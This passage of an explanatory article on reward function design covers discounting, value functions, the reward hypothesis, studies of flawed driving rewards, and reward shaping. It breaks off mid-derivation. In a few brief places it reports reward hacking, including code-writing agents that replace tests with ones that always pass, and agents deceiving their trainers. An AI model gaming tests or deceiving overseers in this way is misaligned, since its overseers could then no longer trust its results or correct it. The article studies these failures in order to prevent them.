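# Reward function design: how the rewards of learning agents are chosen, checked and studied

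## What a reward function is and what choosing one involves

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the reward function is the code or trained model that computes it. Nearly the same learning algorithm can produce a chess player, a racing driver or a controller for a robot arm. The designer steers the agent towards a particular behaviour mainly by choosing the reward function. Reward function design aims to choose one that leads the agent to do what people want.

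Choosing a reward function is hard because an agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward, whether or not the designer intended it, and because a goal that takes one sentence to state in English can be very difficult to express as a number.

### The loop of state, action and reward

The agent acts in an environment, which may be a board game, a simulator or a real room. At each time step, the agent observes the state, the facts about its situation that affect what happens next, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the angles of a robot's joints. It then chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number, which may be positive, negative or zero. Some tasks continue indefinitely, while others are divided into episodes that end, such as single games.

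A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can be a small table or a large neural network, and it can involve chance. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward that follows.

A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, illustrates these parts. The agent starts in cell 0 and can step left or right; stepping left from cell 0 leaves it there. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of 0.

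This reward is sparse, meaning it arrives rarely, here only on success. An agent that tosses a coin for each move needs 20 steps on average to reach cell 4, and until it gets there, the reward doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones. With the goal in cell 100, the average rises to 10,100 steps. A dense reward function, which gives some signal on most steps, would prevent much of that wandering, but the designer would have to decide what the extra signals should be.

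### Return and discounting

What the agent tries to increase is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less. If r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on, then the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In the corridor γ is 0.9. The shortest path takes four actions, with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729. An agent that turns back once on the way needs six actions and gets 0.9⁵, or about 0.590. With no discounting at all (γ = 1) both paths would return exactly 1, and the agent would have no reason to hurry. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end: a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

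The discount factor, γ, can determine which behaviour is best. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture on reward design, Knox describes an agent that can go round either of two loops. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately and then nothing, while the second gives nothing at first and then 2. The first loop is better if γ is below 0.5, and the second is better if it is above 0.5. Knox also calculates that for a driving program that makes ten decisions a second with γ at 0.99, a reward 22.9 seconds away counts for a tenth of its value and one 45.8 seconds away for a hundredth, so events a minute ahead have little effect on its decisions.

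Many learning algorithms need some discounting to stay stable, so Knox distinguishes two discount factors. One is part of the problem and determines which policy is best, and the other is a setting of the algorithm. For tasks that end, he advises designers to leave the problem undiscounted, because people do not judge outcomes by shrinking them a fixed percentage per step. A designer who followed this advice in the corridor could give −1 for every step until the goal. The return would then be easy to read as the negative of the number of steps, −4 for the shortest path and −6 for the path with one turn back.

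### The value function

A value function is the agent's estimate of the return to come from each state. For an agent that takes the shortest path through the corridor, with γ at 0.9, the correct values are these:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each value equals the next reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next cell, and many algorithms learn values through this relation. Suppose all the estimates begin at zero, and the agent raises a cell's estimate whenever a step out of that cell gives a higher value under this relation. On its first episode the agent wanders until it steps from cell 3 into cell 4, collects 1, and raises its estimate for cell 3 to 1. The next time it steps from cell 2 to cell 3 it receives no reward, but cell 3 now has an estimate of 1, so the estimate for cell 2 becomes 0.9. The estimates for cells 1 and 0 rise in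 later episodes. The value function thus carries the reward signal from the goal back along the route, and an agent that always steps towards the higher value now walks straight to the goal.

### AlphaZero with the signs swapped

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, learned from a reward function that gives −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a number v that estimates how the game will end. The program plays against itself, choosing moves for both sides by searching through possible continuations with the network's guidance. At the end of the game, the rules determine the reward z. Training then moves v closer to z and the move probabilities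 closer to the moves that the search favoured. In the vocabulary above, v is the value function.

The program had no human games to copy and no advice on good play. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a champion among conventional chess programs, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Once fully trained, it played Stockfish 100 times without losing. Silver and colleagues ran the same algorithm separately on Go and on shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and it beat leading programs in both games. Only the learning method carried over between games. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

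In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a program of this kind to show how much a program's behaviour depends on its reward. His example plays Reversi, also known as Othello. He supposes that a programmer swaps the signs, so that a loss brings +1 and a win brings −1, and leaves the rest of the code unchanged. The network now gives its highest values to positions that lead to defeat, and the search steers towards them. Both sides in self-play have the new reward, so each has to learn to lose to an opponent that is also trying to lose, which takes skill. The program would become superhuman at "Anti-Reversi" instead of Reversi.

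This is a thought experiment by Byrnes, not a reported training run, but Silver and colleagues' description of their training procedure gives good reason to believe it. The procedure represents winning only through the number z, so if z rewarded losing instead, the same procedure would train the program to lose just as it now trains it to win.

### Reward, value and what the designer wants

Writers often conflate the reward function, the value function and the true objective, which is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The three can differ, and each mismatch causes a different kind of problem.

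Byrnes uses a human example to separate reward from value in a companion post, *Reward Function Design*. He thinks the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning, with pain and food among its built-in rewards, though he grants that neuroscientists dispute this. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, even though taking it would bring a strong reward. Their value function rates the plan to take it as bad, and this rating determines their choice because a plan has to be judged before any reward for it can arrive. Some people go further and alter their own rewards, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

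An agent can learn an aim that fits the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation. For example, an agent trained only in corridors with the goal at the right-hand end may learn to value going right, and may keep going right when the goal is on the left.

The reward function can also differ from the true objective. Knox gives an example from a gridworld, a toy map of squares, in which the agent should reach a goal as quickly as possible. To help the agent, a designer might give 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for every other step. In the corridor, still with γ at 0.9, the direct walk to cell 4 then returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. An agent that walks to cell 3 and then moves back and forth forever between cells 2 and 3 gets about 6.16, so the best policy under this reward never finishes the task.

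Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means earning high reward in a way the designer did not want. Byrnes's companion post gives a more recent example with programs that write code. If the reward counts passed tests, such a program can score well by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

Knox defines a good reward function by how well it matches the true objective. Its expected return (the average over what might happen) should rank the possible outcomes, and gambles between them, in the same order as a person with a stake in the result would. Suppose that person prefers a car that reaches its destination to one that stays parked, and a parked car to a crashed one. Returns of 10, 0 and −50 respect that order. But a drive that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked, although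 Knox's imagined stakeholder would much rather leave the car parked. Ranking the outcomes correctly is not enough, because the sizes of the returns also determine which risks the agent will take.

Designers sometimes deliberately choose a reward function that differs from the true objective. As Booth, Knox and colleagues point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), a reward function that matches the objective exactly is often sparse and hard to learn from. Practitioners frequently replace it with a proxy reward, which may teach the agent faster but may not measure exactly what they want.

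### Two problems under one name

Reinforcement learning textbooks mostly start with a reward function already given. In *The Reward Problem*, a position paper, Google DeepMind researcher Mathewson (2024) argues that this merges two questions. The first, which he calls the RL Problem, is how to maximise a given reward signal without needing too much data. The second, the Reward Problem, is where that signal comes from, including who designs it, how, and why one design might work better than another. Mathewson thinks the field has put a lot of effort into maximising rewards and not nearly enough into finding them.

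He says that rewards have so far come from people. Even the reward for Go, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, required a decision. Rule sets for Go differ in rare cases on how to score a finished game, so programmers had to choose one scoring convention that a computer could apply to any position.

In other projects, people design much more of the reward. For the video game Dota 2, researchers at OpenAI added up many signals from the game, using weights chosen by people who knew it well. They also trained an agent on wins and losses alone. This simpler reward worked, but the agent learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while in the middle of training. Few projects could manage that much training. Sony's researchers first rewarded their Gran Turismo racing agent for progress round the track. The agent sometimes stayed behind a fast opponent, where it could keep earning reward without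 risking a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking.

Mathewson also discusses the reward hypothesis, the claim that a reward signal can express any goal. He argues that even if the hypothesis is true, the right reward function might be impossible to find in practice, or so sparse that the agent never receives a reward to learn from.

In December 2025, Byrnes made a related complaint with more capable agents in mind. He called for a far more robust field of reward function design because, he argued, nobody yet knows what reward function would lead a powerful agent to care about people's welfare, and a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Writing the code is the easy part. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* describes the reward function as a slot in the program that developers can fill with whatever they like.

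### The steps of design

Knox describes the usual way of filling that slot as trial and error. The designer writes a candidate reward function, picks a learning algorithm, trains a policy, and goes back to change the reward if the behaviour is wrong. Within that cycle a designer can draw on several kinds of work:

1. Write the goal down as a rule that scores what happens.
2. Where the agent would seldom meet that reward, add further rewards that guide it towards the goal. This is reward shaping.
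3. Add an intrinsic reward, one that depends on the agent's own learning or knowledge and not on success at the task. A curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states is an example.
4. Where nobody can write the goal down, infer a reward function from the behaviour of people who already do the task well. This is inverse reinforcement learning.
5. Let a computer generate and compare candidate reward functions.
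6. For language models, whose answers rarely have a simple score, train a reward model on human judgements of which answers are better, or find some other source of reward.
7. Test the result for errors and exploits, a job that becomes much harder if the agent is able to deceive the people who train it.

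## Writing a goal down as a reward function

A designer who writes a reward function by hand has to reduce everything that matters about a task to one number per step. This is impossible for some goals. Even when it is possible, as it is for many practical goals, people often write a reward function that expresses a different goal from the one they have in mind. Specialists make this mistake too.

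### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of rewards. Much of the field takes it for granted. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals the hypothesis covers rather than confirming or refuting it.

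Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are full records of what the agent observed and did. The preferences must also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. Much as in Knox's definition of a good reward function, expected return must rank policies in the order the designer prefers. They ask when a Markov reward function, which depends only on the agent's latest observation and action, can do this. A reward that depended on the whole past could express more, but computing it might require remembering everything that had happened.

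A Markov reward function exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under uncertainty, and Bowling and colleagues added the fifth.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The designer can rank any two outcomes, or call them equally good | Promote happiness and justice, with no way to weigh one against the other |
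| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Any set of preferences that runs in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which is better | Make as many deliveries as possible while keeping average complaints under a limit |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst outcome is exactly as good as the middling one | Never accept any risk of a crash, however small, for a faster trip |
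| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1, so it cannot reverse the preference | Do the same thing in every state |

When all five hold, the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ times the value of the rest. This is the ordinary discounted return, except that γ may differ between kinds of step. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that builds the reward function from the preferences.

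The independence axiom is the least obvious of the five, and some sensible goals break it. Suppose a courier robot should make as many deliveries as it can while causing, on average, no more than one complaint a day. Plan A brings three deliveries and one complaint a day, and plan B brings five deliveries and two complaints. Plan A is better because plan B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot follows its plan or stays in the depot, where it makes no deliveries and causes no complaints. Plan A then averages 1.5 deliveries and 0.5 complaints. Plan B averages 2.5 deliveries and 1 complaint, which is within the limit, so plan B is now better. No reward function can reproduce this reversal, because the coin toss averages each plan's expected return with the same depot return, which does not change their order. The designer could subtract a fixed amount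 of reward for each complaint, but that would express a different goal, which allows any number of complaints if there are enough deliveries to offset them.

Having several objectives does not by itself break an axiom. A taxi that balances safety, punctuality and energy use can have a single reward if the designer can say how much of one is worth how much of another.

Researchers disagree about how much the axioms exclude in practice. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, regard completeness and independence as serious restrictions, because some values may have no common scale and independence rules out goals that give special weight to avoiding risk. They want researchers to keep using rewards, but to know what a reward function leaves out and to stay open to other ways of stating goals, such as constraints or logical formulas. Another objection is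 that psychologists have found that people regularly violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that how people behave in pursuit of a goal is separate from what the goal is. That answer deals with people who make mistakes, but not with someone who still cannot rank happiness against justice after careful thought.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

If the goal is one particular policy, a reward for it is easy to write. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes one that gives +1 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. But a designer who can write that reward already knows what to do in every state, so there is little need for learning.

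Richer goals are harder to write as reward functions. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues considered goals given as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Always going north is acceptable, and so is always going east, but switching between them is not.

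A smaller case shows why this fails. An agent visits room 1, then room 2, and then the episode ends. In each room it can take action A or action B. The designer wants consistency, so A in both rooms and B in both rooms are equally good, and anything else is worse. A Markov reward function here consists of four numbers: a₁ and b₁ for the two actions in room 1, and a₂ and b₂ for the two actions in room 2. The possible returns are

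- A then A: a₁ + γa₂
- B then B: b₁ + γb₂
- A then B: a₁ + γb₂
- B then A: b₁ + γa₂

The two consistent returns add up to a₁ + b₁ + γ(a₂ + b₂), and so do the two inconsistent ones. If both consistent policies are optimal, each has the highest possible return, M, so each pair of returns adds up to 2M. Neither inconsistent return can exceed M, so both must equal M. The inconsistent policies are therefore optimal too, whatever the four numbers are. Because the sums are equal, the two consistent policies also cannot both score even slightly higher than the two inconsistent ones.

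The argument also applies to longer tasks. A policy is optimal if it takes a best action in every state it visits. If "always A" and "always B" are both optimal and both visit every state, then A and B are both best actions in every state, so any policy that mixes them is also optimal.

Adding memory to the state solves the problem. If the state in room 2 includes what the agent did in room 1, the reward can be 1 for a matching action and 0 for any other. Bowling and colleagues trace the original failure to temporal γ-indifference. The designer wants A after A and B after B, so the first step reverses the preference about the second. Goals about patterns over time generally need this kind of repair. Reward machines, which Booth and colleagues suggest as an aid for designers, are one way to organise the added memory. A reward machine has a few modes, each with its own reward rule, and events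 in the task switch it between them.

Abel and colleagues also wrote algorithms that take a task and a complete description of a small environment, and either return a suitable reward function or report that none exists. They tested one on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in environments with a few states and actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Tasks that no reward function can express are therefore more than contrived exceptions, although random sets of policies may not resemble the goals people have. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them. A designer who does not know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write a correct reward for it. The algorithms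 are little help in that case because they need a complete description of how every action changes every state, which nobody has for a car in traffic.

### Eight checks and 19 driving papers

Most faulty reward functions fail for more ordinary reasons. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) devised eight checks for common faults. A designer can apply most of the checks without training an agent. The researchers applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every such paper they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues and several from driving venues. They examined ten closely, usually with help from the people who wrote them.

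| Check | What counts as a failure | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 clearly contained shaping, and 2 arguably did |
| Order of preference | People agree that one outcome is better, and the returns rank it lower | 7 of 9 gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked |
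| Risk tolerance | The returns make a gamble worthwhile that people would refuse | 9 of 9 tolerated crashes at least as often as a drunk teenager has them |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way that earns reward | No blatant case, but one racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 lacked at least one |
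| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until the agent did well | 8 of 8 whose designers described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode or the length of a time step | 9 of 10 |

Redundant attributes, trial-and-error design and incomplete descriptions are warnings of a possible problem, while a failure on any of the other checks shows a flaw in the reward function itself. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that some of the verdicts involve judgement. Few papers state their true objective, so it takes interpretation to decide which terms are shaping and which attributes a driving reward ought to have.

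Shaping terms in these papers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight, or not changing lanes. Each is usually good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. A term for fuel cost can also conflict with other aims, but people want to save fuel, while nobody wants straight steering for its own sake. Giving up a little safety margin or time to save enough fuel can therefore make the whole trip better. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged, but of the eight closely examined papers that clearly used shaping, none discussed such a guarantee and only two acknowledged that they were shaping.

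Knox and colleagues checked whether reward functions rank outcomes in the order people prefer by comparing a parked car with one that crashes halfway to its destination. A reward function that gives points for progress can easily score the crash higher. With +1 for every 100 metres and −10 for a crash, a car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip gets 50 − 10 = 40, while the parked car gets 0.

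The two reward functions that ranked these outcomes correctly still failed on risk. To see how the risk check works, let a completed trip earn +1, a crash −c and staying at home 0. If the probability of a crash is q, setting out has an expected return of

(1 − q) × 1 − q × c = 1 − q(1 + c).

This is zero when q = 1/(1 + c), and at that probability the reward function makes driving and staying at home equally good. With c = 10 the threshold is 1/11, so the agent should set out whenever its risk of crashing is below about 9%. Few people would get into a car that crashed on one trip in eleven, so a penalty ten times the size of the reward is less severe than it may look.

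Knox and colleagues converted such thresholds into kilometres per crash. At the threshold, a car completes c trips for every crash, and the crash happens halfway through a trip, so the car covers c + 0.5 trip lengths per crash. For 10-kilometre trips and c = 10, that is 105 kilometres. A designer who wanted at least a million kilometres between crashes would need a c of about 100,000. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions would favour driving with a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Three limitations of this comparison come nowhere near explaining a factor of 2,000: the figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, one of the nine papers concerned a racing video game, and the calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training.

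A practical reason for small crash penalties is that an untrained agent crashes constantly and, with a realistic penalty, may learn to stand still. Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for learning then depends on how well the agent currently drives, whereas the definition of the task should not. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives tolerably, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value.

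The loophole check requires a trained agent. Someone who notices a suspicious habit can compute the return of a run where the agent shows it, edit the run as little as possible to remove the habit, and compute the return again. If the original run has the higher return, the reward function rewards the habit.

### How much a reward function depends on the algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that suits only one algorithm, because the designer keeps adjusting the reward until that algorithm does well. The reward function is then overfit, like a statistical model that fits one set of data so closely that it fails on the next. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function, and then looked for this effect.

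Their experiments used Hungry Thirsty, a small gridworld with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some of the cells. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. A good agent therefore goes to the water when thirsty and otherwise goes to the food and eats.

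Every reward function in the study consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The true objective is [0, 0, 1, 1], in the order hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values between −1 and 1. They discarded the combinations that obviously reward staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each one with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a value for every action in every state. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates) and trained again. They ranked the reward functions in each setting by the total time their agents spent fed during training.

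Booth and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and found almost no relationship. The correlation was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between those for the two learning rates. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since they trained only ten agents per reward function, so they reran the most extreme cases 1,000 times. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents stayed fed for between 87,000 and 102,000 training steps when the discount factor was 0.8, and for between 5,000 and 20,000 when it was 0.99.

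Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues took 107 reward functions that people wrote during the user study described below, and trained agents on them with Q-learning and three algorithms based on neural networks. The correlation was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth, PPO and A2C. With only 107 reward functions, most of these figures are uncertain, but they give no sign that a reward that works well with one algorithm will work well with another. This also casts doubt on published comparisons between algorithms, since the reward may have been tuned for one of them. Booth and colleagues recommend using two rewards, a fixed one that defines the problem and is used to score the results, and an adjustable one that helps a given algorithm learn.

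### Thirty experts in a small gridworld

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people to solve Hungry Thirsty. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates, so "expert" here does not imply years of engineering practice. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 people worked on a 6 × 6 grid, which proved difficult, so the other 18 had a 4 × 4 grid.

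To test each submission, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under the submitted reward, so that poor training could not affect the result, and checked whether it fed the agent as well as the best policy under the true objective. 83% of the reward functions passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were as far apart as possible. The other 53% failed to encode the task, because participants were supposed to write a reward that worked in every layout.

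Overfitting was also common. Twenty-two people had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward function that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which kept agents fed for an average of 138,092 steps of training under the DDQN algorithm, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which kept them fed for an average of only 1,031.

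97% of participants added shaping, although every algorithm available to them could learn from the simple reward function [0, 0, 1, 1].

The likely cause, based on the recordings, is that participants in 83% of the sessions rated how good each state was and used the ratings as rewards. The best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, gets 1. The worst, being both, gets −1, and the other two get values in between. But the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so it can collect a large total from a merely acceptable state if it can stay there.

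One participant who reasoned this way submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], under which the best policy is never to leave the water. An agent that stays there and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, and collects up to 0.3 per step. In the hardest layout of the small grid, food and water are nine steps apart. An agent that leaves for food collects 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way if it doesn't become thirsty, then earns 10 by eating for about ten steps before thirst returns. It then walks back hungry and thirsty for nine steps at −1 each. The trip earns a total of 3.7 over 28 steps, compared with up to 8.4 for staying at the water.

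Under [0, 0, 1, 1], the same trip earns 10 and standing at the water earns nothing. The 0.3 was meant to reflect that being only hungry is better than being both hungry and thirsty, but it caused the problem by rewarding the agent for each step spent hungry. The reward that kept the corridor agent walking back and forth has the same fault.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One noted that an agent might collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food. That person's reward function still gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners. Knowing about the problem is evidently not enough to avoid it, at least within an hour. Hungry Thirsty is a single toy task, and Booth and colleagues caution that other tasks may produce other errors. But designers seem unlikely to do better on tasks with dozens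 of terms instead of four numbers.

### From objectives to terms to weights

Two papers from 2026 replace trial and error with a guided procedure. Both split the work into choosing what to measure and deciding how much each measurement should count. In both, people compare whole outcomes instead of rating single steps.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) presents a method for people with no training in reinforcement learning. The designer lists everything the agent should achieve, then asks why each item matters, and why that reason matters, until no new reasons come up. In a driving task, for example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. The designer then chooses a measure for each of these basic objectives, such as the length of the trip in seconds or its cost in dollars.

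A designer's first list of measurements is usually longer than the reward needs. To shorten it, the designer draws a diagram of which measurements cause which others and gives each one a cost, such as the expense of collecting it. A measurement counts as covered if it is in the reward or if all its direct causes are covered. If harsh braking were the only cause of both passenger discomfort and tyre wear, including harsh braking in the reward would cover all three. An algorithm finds the cheapest set that covers everything the designer cares about, which also removes duplicate terms.

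The weights come from asking the designer to choose between invented trips, such as one of 30 minutes for $10 and one of 20 minutes for $15. A designer who picks the faster trip values ten minutes at more than $5, which rules out every combination of weights that implies otherwise. The next question is chosen to rule out roughly half of the remaining combinations. The number of questions needed grows only a little faster than the number of terms in the reward.

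The procedure assumes that somebody knows the causal diagram and that every answer is correct, since one wrong answer would permanently exclude the correct weights. Replacing outcomes with their causes also conflicts with the advice to reward outcomes rather than ways of behaving. In one example, Shi and Knox measure collision avoidance by peak acceleration, so a car that braked hard to prevent a crash would score badly. They prove that their algorithms work as claimed under these assumptions, but they report no experiments or user trials.

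Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use language models for more of the process. Their method, EARS, starts with a short description of the task and of what the agent can observe. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and produce a few measurable terms, written as code, with a plausible range for each. For setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, the terms might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and the hospital capacity. EARS then generates outcomes by picking random values within those ranges, and a judge chooses between pairs of them. EARS selects the pairs for which the judge's choice is most uncertain, and the two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two terms to keep the comparison simple. The judge's choices determine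 the weight of each term. No agent has to act in the real environment or a simulator to produce the reward, which matters where trial runs are slow or dangerous.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulations of pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two true objectives for each. They scored each learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 simulated runs matched the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. In the more realistic of their two setups, the judge was a language model given a written description of the objective. For the first insulin objective, EARS scored 0.85, while a reward function that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. In traffic, EARS did worse than the directly written reward function on one objective. Even with a far more detailed description, based on the code of the true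 reward function, EARS scored 0.32 on the first pandemic objective and 0.20 on the first traffic objective. Both approaches mostly did well on the second objective in each simulation.

In the other setup, the true reward function supplied the answers. When direct writing did badly, EARS usually beat it by a wide margin. But a true reward function scores real steps, not invented outcomes, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a substitute judge to the true ranking of the same 500 runs that they used for scoring. This probably inflates EARS's results.

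Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also didn't train any agents with the finished rewards, because training in these simulations takes a lot of computing, so it is not yet known how an agent would behave under them. They had no human judges either. An invented outcome may be physically impossible, such as a pandemic with no rules, few hospital beds and hardly any patients, and they propose a study with experts in each domain to find out whether people can compare such outcomes sensibly.

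## Reward shaping: adding hints without changing the goal

Even a reward function that expresses the goal correctly can be too sparse to learn from. Jette Randløv, then a doctoral student at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, ran into a mild form of this problem when she trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle. The agent observed the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing and the position of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over.

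In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) gives two reasons why such feedback is hard to learn from. A penalty is a single number, so an agent that has just turned the handlebars slightly to the right cannot tell whether it should have turned them further or not at all. The penalty also comes late. If the agent steers back and forth and then falls, some of those actions may have caused the fall and others may have delayed it. The agent fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance.

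This agent fell often while it was learning, so it received its penalty often. A reward for reaching a distant point is much rarer, because a rider who can barely stay upright will almost never get there by accident. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, much as an animal trainer rewards a dog for the first parts of a trick.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, gave their agent the harder task of balancing and riding to a goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, their first reward function gave the agent a bonus for getting closer to the goal and had no penalty for moving further from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned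 reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

The back-and-forth loop in the corridor comes from the same mistake, and an extra reward of 1 for reaching the goal does not always prevent it. Suppose that the designer adds 0.5 for each step to the right and charges nothing for a step to the left. With γ at 0.9, walking straight to the goal returns

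0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.729 ≈ 2.45.

Walking to cell 3 and then moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever gives a return of about 3.08, so the best policy still never reaches the goal.

A small enough bonus would avoid the loop, but in a realistic task nobody knows how small it has to be. In this corridor, the loop gives a higher discounted return than reaching the goal once the bonus exceeds about 0.27. If γ is 0.99, that limit falls to about 0.02, because the agent then gives more weight to later laps.

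Penalizing steps in the wrong direction is better, but a penalty equal to the bonus is slightly too small. With +0.5 for a step right and −0.5 for a step left, a trip from cell 0 to cell 1 and back still earns 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05, because the penalty comes one step later and is discounted by γ = 0.9. The shaping reward therefore has to account for discounting.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that a safe bonus takes. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

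F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that adding this bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, however good or bad the potential is.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and ends in s_N after N steps. Its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, as do γ²Φ(s₂) and −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends survive:

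γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

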